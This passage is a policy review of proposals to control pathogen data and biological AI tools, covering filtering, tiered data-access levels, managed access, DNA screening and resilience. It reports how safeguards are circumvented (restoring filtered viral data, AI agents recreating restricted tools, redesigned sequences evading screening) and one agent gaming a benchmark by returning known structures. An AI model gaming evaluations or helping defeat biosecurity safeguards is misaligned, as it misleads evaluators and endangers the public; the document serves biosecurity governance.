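Filtering works no matter who is using the model, but it might not have helped much here. Much of Claude's assistance was with writing, analysis and planning, which a filtered model could still provide, and the users were specialists who could supply the relevant papers themselves. Users can also get around voluntary filtering, like voluntary blocking, by switching to a model whose developer does neither.

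Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, doubts that stronger safeguards on leading models will do much to prevent biological threats, because specialised tools matter more than chatbots for biological design. Tu's results, published a month later, weaken that argument somewhat, although predicting an amino acid is far easier than designing a virus.

### What companies ask of governments

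Neither of the main policy documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 asks governments to restrict training data. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers test their models for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. It also wants governments to have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Its biology proposals include mandatory screening of DNA orders, enforceable safety standards for privately funded laboratories and vetting for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

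Anthropic's proposed duties would also leave out most biological models. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the larger Evo 2 model would have taken about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

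OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It makes no policy requests of governments, though OpenAI has separately endorsed particular bills. The framework sorts models into tiers by how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, and requires safeguards to match each tier. It mentions training data only as something to protect from theft.

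In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists "dataset governance" and DNA synthesis screening among the safeguards that society as a whole should provide. It does not specify which data to govern or who should govern it. It also warns that AI agents may help users restore capabilities that developers have filtered out.

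Developers who want to exclude dangerous data have to decide for themselves which data are dangerous. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance, which leaves some developers to "make their best guess" and exclude viral data voluntarily. Pannu has worked with such developers as a co-author of the papers on Evo 2 and *ESMC 6B*, a newer protein model. Evo 2's developers kept data on viruses that infect bacteria, while ESM3's removed viral data more generally, along with some proteins from other dangerous organisms.

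## What has been proposed for controlling pathogen data?

The most developed proposal for deciding which biological data are too dangerous to share freely appears in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), a group of scientists and lawyers that includes Pannu, ask governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. A technical companion, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, shares six authors with the article and contains the details. The proposal builds on a statement that researchers endorsed in 2025.

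### The Asilomar anniversary statement

The 1975 meeting at Asilomar produced a single statement, which became the blueprint for the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. Participants in the anniversary summit in February 2025 instead spent three months drafting and endorsing 27 separate texts, which they called entreaties. Each needed support from at least 10 percent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* puts the minimum at 30 people, which implies about 300 attendees. The more than 100 researchers who endorsed the entreaty on AI were therefore perhaps a third of the summit.

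In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), Bromberg, Altman and colleagues expect AI to bring great benefits to biology but warn that it could also help people develop biological weapons. Their suggestions include a tiered system of "data access levels", inspired by the biosafety levels that set precautions in laboratories. They say tiers would not be enough without other measures, such as encryption and checks on users' credentials. They also concede that many of the safeguards under discussion do not exist yet or have not been adequately tested.

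The summit's working group on data access discussed Evo 2. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added back the viral data that its developers had excluded from training and posted the resulting model on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Rice University concludes that a developer's precautions will fail without shared, enforceable rules on access.

The 100 researchers endorsed only the entreaty, which the *Science* article says it expands on. Axios incorrectly reported that they had endorsed the five-level framework itself. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, more accurately described what they endorsed as a call for safeguards on high-risk datasets. Only four of the article's twelve authors had joined the entreaty. The endorsements show that many scientists support some control on data, but not that they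 support these particular levels.

### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues assign a dataset to a level based on what an AI model could learn from it, not on a list of named pathogens. Data on a newly discovered virus could therefore fall under the rules at once, but someone has to predict what a model would learn from it. The name Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) is modeled on the biosafety levels (BSL) for laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond, so work in a BSL-4 laboratory, the most secure kind, doesn't necessarily produce BDL-4 data.

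**BDL-0** covers all data that the other levels do not name, and carries no restrictions. The higher levels name only types of data that concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would fall here by default. In *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu agreed that 99 percent was a good guess for the share of biological data at this level, but said nobody has the numbers to check.

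**BDL-1** covers data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, that could teach a model the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The authors would restrict these data because ESM3 and Evo 2 performed poorly on viruses after their developers excluded such material from training. They would place the data at the lowest restricted level because sequences and structures do not directly reveal what makes a virus dangerous. Users would need an account, and the host would check that they were legitimate researchers.

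**BDL-2** is the first level to cover functional data. It applies to virus families that could cause pandemics in animals, and to traits such as which species a virus can infect, whether it can cross into people, how long it survives in the environment and whether diagnostic tests miss it. The authors rank the levels by pandemic risk, and BDL-2 is presumably below the next level because animal viruses threaten people less directly. Users would have to prove their identity through formal accreditation.

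**BDL-3** covers data on virus families likely to infect people, and on four traits: how easily a virus spreads, how severe a disease it causes, and how well it evades immunity and resists drugs and vaccines. Pannu points out that the US government already watches for most of these traits in laboratory experiments, so the proposal extends an existing concern to data. Users would have to prove their identity and get approval for a particular purpose.

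**BDL-4** covers data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics. A BDL-3 dataset could teach a model how a dangerous trait varies, and a BDL-4 dataset would also give it examples that exceed what is known in nature. Users would have to pass "pre-screening", which the authors do not define but which presumably means vetting people before they can apply for any particular use. Pannu expects the top two levels to affect a few dozen laboratories at most, and thinks those laboratories probably already limit access to their data.

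The technical safeguards accumulate from one level to the next.

| Level | Check on the user | Main safeguards added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, watermarks, alerts shared between institutions |
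| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment, decoy records, checks on how the user types |
| BDL-4 | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

A watermark is a hidden identifier that would help officials trace a leaked dataset to its source. A decoy is a fake record that no legitimate user should need, so opening it sets off an alarm. Alerts could flag someone who downloads an unusual amount of data in the week before leaving a job.

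Some of these tools are far from ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve once someone edits the data, and that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden while researchers work on them. Checks on identity and purpose are much better established, since hosts of medical data already use them. A first version of the framework would have to rely mainly on these checks.

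### Why functional data rank above sequences

The ranking depends on how hard it is to predict traits such as transmissibility from genetic sequences alone. The authors think it is hard because a virus's effects arise from many complex and noisy processes in cells and bodies. Functional data provide measurements of such traits. Pannu describes sequences as observations of what exists, while experiments that change a gene and measure the result give some insight into cause and effect. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) call functional data a current barrier to more capable models.

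The other reason is that few laboratories can produce functional data on dangerous viruses, which gives governments a small number of places to apply controls. Sequencing, by contrast, has become so cheap that GenBank, a public American database, holds more than 40 petabytes of mostly raw sequence data, by Pannu's account. The advantage of having few laboratories to control may not last. According to the 2025 paper, automated laboratories, including ones that researchers hire remotely, can do a growing share of the work of producing data.

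The evidence for the ranking is weak. All the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues cite in support of data controls changed what models learned about viral sequences and proteins, which is BDL-1 material. In one, further training on viral sequences made Evo 2 better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, would escape immunity. Immune evasion is one of the traits that BDL-3 is meant to protect, so a model can learn something about it from data two levels lower. The AI Security Institute's October 2026 experiment, led by Maiwald, a co-author of the companion, also removed only sequences, so it does not settle the matter. The authors call their levels hypotheses, and accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data.

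### Why the rules cover only new data

The proposal focuses on new data and leaves existing datasets alone. Pannu says that removing them from the internet would take a "Herculean effort" and would probably not be worth it. AI has made large biological datasets valuable, and Pannu expects big investments in new ones from the OpenAI Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub and the US government's Genesis Mission, a programme announced in late 2025 to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. Funders could attach conditions to such projects before anyone collects the data.

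A 2012 dispute over bird flu research shows why timing matters. Two research groups had made the virus more transmissible between ferrets, and the journals that received their papers asked the US government what to do with the results. The researchers had already done the experiments, so officials could only argue about how much to publish. Pannu wants scientists to settle such questions before the data exist.

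Limiting the rules to new data greatly weakens BDL-1. Public databases already hold enough viral sequences to reverse a filter cheaply, as Maiwald and colleagues showed, so restricting future sequences would matter mainly for newly discovered viruses. The exemption for existing data should do less damage at the higher levels if most of the important functional data have yet to be produced.

### Who would classify a dataset

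Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules on which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. The *Science* article recommends, more generally, that governments set up "diverse expert panels", as quoted in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026).

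The scientist leading a project would make the first classification before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review that decision within a guaranteed time, which the proposal does not specify. The Board or some of its members would review the more concerning types of experiment themselves.

The authors want the rules to leave little room for judgement. They criticise American policies on dual-use research for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, since people can disagree about what that means. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. They regard these definitions as a first draft and leave the Board to turn them into objective tests,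 which may be the hardest part of the scheme.

They also want a neutral body to enforce the rules. The NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has often regulated that research too, delegating much of the work to committees at the institutions it funds. The authors think this gives too much power to people who aren't objective about the risks. But in their scheme a scientist would still make the first decision, and a committee at the same institution could make the second. The scheme's independence would come mainly from the Board and appeals.

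A scientist could appeal against a classification to an independent body. The authors compare this to the right to challenge decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services before independent tribunals. They want researchers to have the same right when the government refuses them access to data, largely because of the complaints about the NIH's committees on genetic data.

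The Board would revisit the rules regularly as AI and data collection advanced, although the proposal sets no interval. In *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues ask governments to reassess the restrictions to refine them. Governments would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

### What the privacy precedents show

The authors argue in *Science* that scientists already accept tiered access to data when patients' privacy is at stake. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, their examples include the NIH health research database All of Us and OpenSAFELY, a British platform for studying medical records.

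OpenSAFELY is the more useful example because it is a trusted research environment, and it shows that such an environment can work at national scale. According to the National Academies, it holds records on 58 million people, more than 99 percent of England's population. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* allows only aggregated figures to leave its COVID-19 service and requires staff and researchers to suppress small numbers that might identify a patient.

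A table of vaccination rates reveals little about any one patient, but an AI model trained on dangerous data might keep much of what made them dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that the existing platforms do not support large-scale AI training. Theirs would need much more computing power, perhaps through a partnership with a large cloud company, and would have to prevent users from extracting the training data from a model. They would also bar users from exporting the parameters of models trained on highly hazardous data.

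Privacy rules also protect identifiable people, who can often consent to the use of their data, whereas a pandemic threatens everyone and nobody can consent on the world's behalf. Pannu argues that societies have built strong protections for individuals but much weaker ones against collective risks like this. The medical precedents therefore show that controlled access is feasible, but not how strict it should be for pathogens.

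### An example from funding to access

In a hypothetical example of the proposed process, a university laboratory applies for a grant to measure how well natural variants of a virus evade immunity. The virus is from a family that infects people. Before starting work, the lead scientist enters the virus family, the trait and the planned amount of data into the Board's tool, which returns BDL-3. The university's committee confirms this within the deadline. If the committee had chosen BDL-4, the scientist could have appealed.

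The measurements then go into a trusted research environment, not a public database. Pannu would prefer universities or large research collaborations to run these environments under government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones. A small laboratory might not be able to afford its own, so the authors want Congress to pay for a shared platform, which user fees could help maintain.

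If some of the variants evade immunity better than any known natural strain, and the virus family could cause a human pandemic, the results would seem to belong in BDL-4. The proposal includes no step for reclassifying a dataset after the results come in, although many experiments are done to find out something that nobody could predict.

A year later, a researcher at another institution asks to use the data to train a model that predicts whether vaccines will keep working. The host verifies the researcher's identity and approves the stated purpose, and the researcher's institution signs an agreement that forbids other uses. The researcher logs in with a physical security key, sends code to the environment and trains the model there. Software monitors for unusual behaviour, and a person checks the results before they leave the environment.

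The researcher can publish the model's overall accuracy but probably can't post the model online. Pannu says that anyone who shares a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should do so securely. It is less clear what the researcher could do if the host had refused the request. The authors promise appeals against government decisions, which may not cover a refusal by a university running its own environment.

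### What the authors ask of governments, funders and journals

Most of the proposal needs legislation. Congress would have to create the Board, give its rules legal force, fund the shared platform and provide for appeals. The rules would bind every scientist, including those at private companies who take no public money, so the full proposal belongs to the fifth stage of government action, binding law. The authors insist on covering everyone because much research on pathogens and biological models happens outside publicly supported institutions.

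If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH and its foreign equivalents to write initial rules themselves. These rules would be funding conditions, the fourth stage, so they would not cover privately funded laboratories. The authors regard an NIH-only system as undesirable but useful in the meantime. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (2026), Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield discuss both routes and note that most of the data in the higher levels comes from the United States. American rules could therefore cover much of the problem at first, but the authors think the framework will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar.

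The companion gives journals no duties. The *Science* paper addresses governments, life-science funders and "other organizations", which could include publishers. This gap is significant because a journal that requires authors to publish their underlying data would be asking some of them to break the rules. Someone would have to decide whether a paper could appear with its most sensitive measurements held in a restricted database, and how reviewers would check those measurements.

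## What has the think-tank debate covered?

Controlling data is one of at least six ways researchers have proposed to stop AI from helping someone cause a biological disaster. The others include restricting AI tools, screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks sooner, making laboratories safer and using AI to build better defences. Most authors want several at once but disagree about where to intervene first, which matters to a government with a limited budget and little legislative time.

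### Who takes part

A handful of institutions produce most of the proposals. Pannu, who has done much to make the case for data controls, works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, has focused on access to AI tools, while RAND has published on nearly every option. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has written about screening DNA orders, and the Belfer Center has written about national preparedness. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has recently started working on laboratory safety. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) has closer ties to the scientists who build and use biological tools, and is more sceptical of restricting those tools.

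Former officials connect these institutions to government. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the Belfer report, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The report's core advisers included Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Eric Lander, a former White House science adviser. Sherwood-Randall and her colleagues also consulted current and former senior officials and included an appendix on legislative proposals. The Atlantic Council, the think tank that houses the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, describes the commission as a privately funded body of former high-level policymakers.

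The same experts often appear in several projects. Sarah Carter, who co-wrote NTI's framework for access to AI tools, advised on EBRC's paper, as did Stephanie Guerra, who later led RAND's main report. Toby Webster co-wrote the technical companion to the *Science* proposal on data, was lead author of the index of biological tools from which NTI adapted its list of misuse scenarios, and commented on NTI's draft. Several reports recommend tiered access, but their recommendations are not entirely independent.

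### What closed meetings publish

Some of the discussion happens at small meetings. On 14 and 15 January 2026, RAND and Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, brought 22 people together in Washington. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) lists AI researchers, industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers" among them. The participants worked in small teams on problems such as the capabilities of AI models, weak points in supply chains and gaps in governance. Each team had to say what its ideas would depend on and how they might fail. RAND published the results in May as a portfolio of strategies, with preliminary plans for carrying them out and suggestions about who should be responsible.

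An earlier meeting had more visible links to government. RAND and NTI held it in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions attended, according to the proceedings, which RAND published seven months later as *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025).

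Proceedings like these are good evidence of which ideas were circulating and when, but much weaker evidence of influence. Guerra co-wrote the proceedings of the Washington workshop and then led RAND's August report, so the workshop probably shaped that report. But published documents don't show whether an official who attended a meeting, or read about it, later acted on what they learned. If a government adopts an idea that a think tank proposed first, its officials may have taken it from the think tank, a private conversation or their own staff.

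NTI was more open than most about its sources. It named its interviewees and workshop participants in an appendix but attributed particular remarks only to "one interviewee" or "a few interviewees", so readers cannot tell who raised which objection.

### Controlling data at the source

Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI in February 2026, argues for starting with data because restricting one model achieves little if someone else can train a similar model on the same data. Yassif adds that most of the data needed for future biological models do not exist yet, so there is still time to decide who may use them. Like Pannu, Yassif thinks removing data that are already public would be futile. It could also do harm, because public health systems rely on those data.

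The filtering experiments support part of this case. Models trained without data on viral proteins make worse predictions about them, but anyone with the missing data can restore the ability cheaply. Yassif also asks how broad the controls would need to be, which those experiments do not settle. If controlling data on human pathogens were enough, most biologists would hardly notice the controls. If models could learn the same things from a wider range of biological data, the controls would either have to cover much more of biology or provide less benefit.

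EBRC's main paper, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), gives data controls a limited role. Rivera points out that biological models already have far less data to learn from than language models do, and that vaccine developers also need the data linking a virus's genome to the severity of disease. Restrictions could also be unfair, since rich institutions could generate their own data or negotiate privileged access while poorer ones went without. Rivera still accepts tiered controls for a small set of sensitive or high-consequence data, provided someone pays for the infrastructure to use them.

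Rivera prefers the model used by the NIH's All of Us database, which approves researchers rather than individual projects. A researcher's institution signs a contract taking responsibility for its users. The researcher completes training, passes an examination and agrees to a code of conduct, and after that only has to describe each new project. This would be quicker for scientists than the top levels of the scheme in *Science*, where the host must approve each intended use. But it would give the host fewer chances to refuse a worrying project by someone it had already approved.

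Rivera is even more skeptical of filtering and says it should not be a primary means of reducing risk from biological tools. The AI Security Institute's experiment a year later supported this view for open-weight models of the size it tested.

RAND's August 2026 report treats data controls as one layer among several. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, an Axios article, Owens (2026) describes the report's nine strategies as ways to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. Controls on data and biological tools both fall under managing access to information. Guerra told Owens that much of drug companies' data is proprietary and therefore already restricted, and that open data and tools, including those from universities and research institutes, are more concerning. Guerra wants large public projects to produce data for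 curing diseases, with "tiered systems of access" for the datasets most useful for misuse.

Rivera and Guerra differ most on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Rivera wants federal agencies to identify specific threats first, because controls on vaguely defined risks may burden science for no benefit. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion piece for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) wants defences in place before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become undeniable. Guerra's argument is particularly strong for data, since nobody can take back a dataset after publishing it. It is weaker for measures that a government could introduce quickly once the threat became clearer.

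### Managing access to tools

In January 2026, NTI published the most detailed plan for controlling the tools themselves, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Its premise is that developers can never take back a tool once they have released its code, data and parameters. Users can remove any safeguards and pass the tool on. A developer that instead runs the tool on its own computers and takes requests through an application programming interface (API) can watch for unusual use and refuse dangerous requests.

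Such controls could apply to many biological tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source.

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels. For all but the lowest level, they would let more people use a tool through an API than download it. The examples in the table are theirs.

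| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full tool | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
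| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of what variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The checks on users become stricter as the risk rises. Users who only have to show that they are identifiable and legitimate would need little more than a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution. Users who must also have a reason to use the tool might be asked for a video call or government identification, and the host would look for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the host would examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knew about the work. Even these checks are less strict than those DNA suppliers often make when someone orders a sequence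 resembling part of a pathogen, which can include signed approval from a biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a computer tool provides no physical material.

A tool's risk level depends mainly on how useful it would be for misuse, but the level can also rise if the developers used new experimental data, if the tool can produce designs unlike anything known, or if it works across many kinds of organism. The concern with new data brings NTI's framework close to the proposal in *Science* by Bloomfield and colleagues, who would restrict functional data much like the measurements that would put a tool at NTI's fourth level. The University of Virginia commentary *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes the two proposals as complementary. An important difference is that NTI offers guidance for developers to apply to their own tools, whereas Bloomfield and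 colleagues want an independent board to write binding rules. Under NTI's approach, a developer who hopes for many users has a reason to choose a low level.

#### Objections from tool developers

Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological tools, partly because of its cost. The academic groups that build many of these tools seldom have money for servers, software maintenance and staff to check users. NTI's interviewees agreed that managed access would be expensive. Some also worried about who would run a shared platform, since foreign scientists might not trust one run by the US government. One interviewee feared that some researchers would withhold their identities in case their interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

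Restrictions also make tools less useful and harder to evaluate. Researchers often want to fine-tune a model for their own problem or connect it to other software, which many APIs do not allow. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of scientists complained to *Nature* that even the peer reviewers could not examine the code, and that a limit of ten submissions a day prevented proper testing. They warned that other researchers would waste effort recreating the model, as had already happened with AlphaFold 2. To address this objection, Carter and Butchello count peer review and reproduction of results as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. They also argue that an API can make a tool more accessible, because users do not need powerful computers or the expertise to run it themselves.

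Rivera's most important objection is that nobody has agreed which tools are dangerous. Rivera shows that the amount of computing used to train a tool can be a misleading guide to its danger, though regulators have been tempted to use it because it is easy to measure. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, took about 640 times as much computing to train as RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, although designing them is arguably more hazardous. NTI's levels are based on what a tool can do, which is a better test, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to measure it.

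#### Can AI agents rebuild a restricted tool?

Managed access assumes that people who cannot get a tool will find it hard to make their own. In October 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio reported that AI coding agents are making it easier to do so. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four such agents could reproduce selected functions of three published biological tools.

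The agents largely succeeded with the two simpler tools. For an unnamed molecule-design tool whose code has never been public, all four agents matched or nearly matched the published score. For ProteinMPNN, a popular tool for designing protein sequences, Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 112 percent of the original's score and Kimi K3's reached 98 percent. A score above 100 percent means the agent's version did better on one measure, and the researchers do not claim that it was a better tool overall.

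No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly only by returning known protein structures instead of designing new ones, and the best attempts by Opus 5 reached 60 percent. The time and computing limits may explain some of this failure, since the tool's published training code also scored zero under them. An attempt cost about 13 to 31 dollars on average, depending on the tool. OpenFold, the earlier recreation of AlphaFold 2, required dozens of academics.

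The results are more troubling for managed access because keeping methods secret helped little, and refusals by one company's model would not have stopped anyone. With ProteinMPNN, agents that had only the abstract of the original paper averaged 84.5 percent of the original's score, compared with 92.2 percent for those that had the full text. Claude Fable 5 declined to attempt the tasks, but two of the agents that took part used open-weight models.

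The test is also limited evidence. It covered only three tools, and the researchers scored only part of what each can do. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and in 17 of 24 attempts the researchers found signs that the agents remembered details of it from their training. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the training data, whereas someone trying to copy a tool at NTI's fourth risk level would usually have to obtain unpublished measurements of dangerous pathogens first.

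This result strengthens the argument for controlling data. Carter and Butchello had already recognised that a competent user with a tool's code and training data can make an equivalent, and that a developer can sometimes protect a tool by restricting its data instead. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that their agents did not need the original code, and say their findings support further work on data governance. When the underlying data are public, people can get around both filters and tool restrictions with few resources. For tools trained on public databases, managed access may only delay a capable user, though it would still stop casual misuse and let the host keep records.

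### Screening DNA orders first

Many scientists who build protein design tools would rather intervene later, when a design becomes a physical object. Rivera describes a January 2025 workshop where several of them argued that a design on a computer is not itself a hazard. Turning designs into working molecules usually takes extensive laboratory testing, and almost everyone who attempts it has to order custom DNA. A check on those orders would apply whether the customer had used a restricted model, an open one or no AI at all. It would also leave scientists free to share data and tools. By April 2025, 186 people had signed the same community's commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design.

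The usual reply is that AI could undermine the screening. Suppliers compare orders with lists of known dangerous sequences, but an AI-designed sequence might do the same harm without resembling anything listed. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls static lists insufficient for a world where people can easily design new organisms. CSIS judged that such designs were well beyond the AI systems of the time but might be closer than they seemed. The paper recommends more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards.

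Rivera also supports better screening but rejects the view that it is enough. If tools become more reliable, people will need to test fewer designs to find one that works, so laboratory testing will be less of an obstacle. Screening is one of the last chances to stop someone, and Rivera thinks identifying a threat while it is still a design would be more effective. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to extend screening to benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it.

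Choosing to screen DNA first does not avoid the question of who should have access to sensitive data, because better screening may itself need such data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want suppliers to judge sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble, and Rivera recommends funding models that predict a protein's function from its sequence. Developers would probably have to train such models on some of the functional data that others want to restrict. Carter and Butchello describe a case in which this tension has already appeared. Microsoft researchers tested whether AI-redesigned sequences could get past screening software, and decided that some of the resulting data and tools were too risky to publish openly. They now offer tiered access to these through a biosecurity organisation.

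### Preparing to detect and survive an attack

The Belfer Center's August 2026 report starts from the premise that some attempted attacks will get past every preventive measure. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues doubt that governments can still rely on threatening punishment or on keeping the means of attack from attackers, because too many people could soon have those means. Their alternative, "deterrence by resilience", is to make an attack less likely to succeed. Attackers have less to gain if a country notices an outbreak early, identifies who caused it and quickly produces treatments.

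They propose a national system that would monitor wastewater for pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material it found, so that it could detect agents nobody had listed. They also propose better methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its makers, reserve manufacturing capacity, and hospitals ready to start clinical trials in an emergency. All of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks and accidents, so they would be worth having even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than the authors fear.

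The main weakness is that detection begins only after people have been exposed. Deterrence also assumes that attackers care about their odds of success, and some terrorist groups might attack anyway. Resilience is expensive, and governments tend to lose interest between emergencies. The paper proposes a trust fund for monitoring, with automatic triggers for emergency money, evidently to address this last problem.

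The Belfer report emphasizes resilience, but its recommendations on data are among the strongest from any of these institutions. It calls for a dedicated federal office to oversee biological data, wider use of access controls based on a dataset's sensitivity, and more transparency from AI developers about the biological data they train on. The first two resemble the proposal in *Science*. The third addresses a problem that access controls would not solve, which is that outsiders can rarely tell what data a company's model was trained on. A disclosure rule would not remove any data from training, but without one a regulator would struggle to check whether developers had followed a rule to exclude data.

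The same authors want the country to produce more biological data. They propose a public-private institute, with its own computing and datasets, to develop advanced biological AI and use it to study threats and design treatments. They see no conflict, because they think the infrastructure that supports innovation can also provide security. That is plausible if the institute controls access from the start, but otherwise it could become a large new source of the data the proposed office was meant to protect.

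### Making laboratories safer

In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that the debate has paid too much attention to people with bad intentions, and call for more work on accidents. Laboratory accidents are well documented in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI will probably lead more people to do more ambitious experiments, some of them as hobbyists or in under-resourced laboratories with no safety staff. Sudarshan and Hersman call such hobbyists and laboratories "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but whose work could still go wrong.

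They set out four priorities. Anyone seeking access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities would first have to show that their laboratory meets safety standards. A central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, funders and investors would consider safety standards before backing a laboratory. Insurers and investors could influence private laboratories, which are not bound by the conditions on public grants. Laboratories run by robots would need rules on physical containment and on when to halt an experiment.

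Most laboratory accidents do much less damage than a deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen might, and safety training will not stop someone who intends to cause a pandemic. GovAI accepts this objection and describes laboratory safety as the foundation of a layered defence, not a substitute for measures against misuse. Tracking dangerous materials, for example, makes both theft and accidents less likely. But GovAI's priorities concern what people do in laboratories and would do little to limit what a model learns.

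### Investing in AI for defence

Another group of experts worries less about withholding AI capabilities than about whether defenders will use them. After a public meeting in June 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its list of priority technologies. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the commission calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, drug and vaccine development, and tracing the source of an outbreak.

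There is good evidence that AI can help with some of this. Owens reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. A defence that worked against many pathogens would also protect people from threats that regulators had not anticipated, which a data rule would not cover.

However, defenders face delays that attackers don't. Even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, the vaccine still needs trials, approval and manufacturing before it protects anyone. Defensive research can also create the risk it is meant to reduce. Carter and Butchello point out that a tool built for vaccine developers could also help someone design a worse virus. Anthropic withheld protein design and some other biological abilities from general users of its most capable model.

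The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and its recommendations include work on model evaluations and safeguards. Its position differs from the others mainly in where it would spend money. For data policy, this means that defensive researchers need fast, dependable access to the most sensitive datasets. A badly run system of controls would hold them back, but a well-run one might serve them better than today's scattered databases.

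### Common ground and neglected questions

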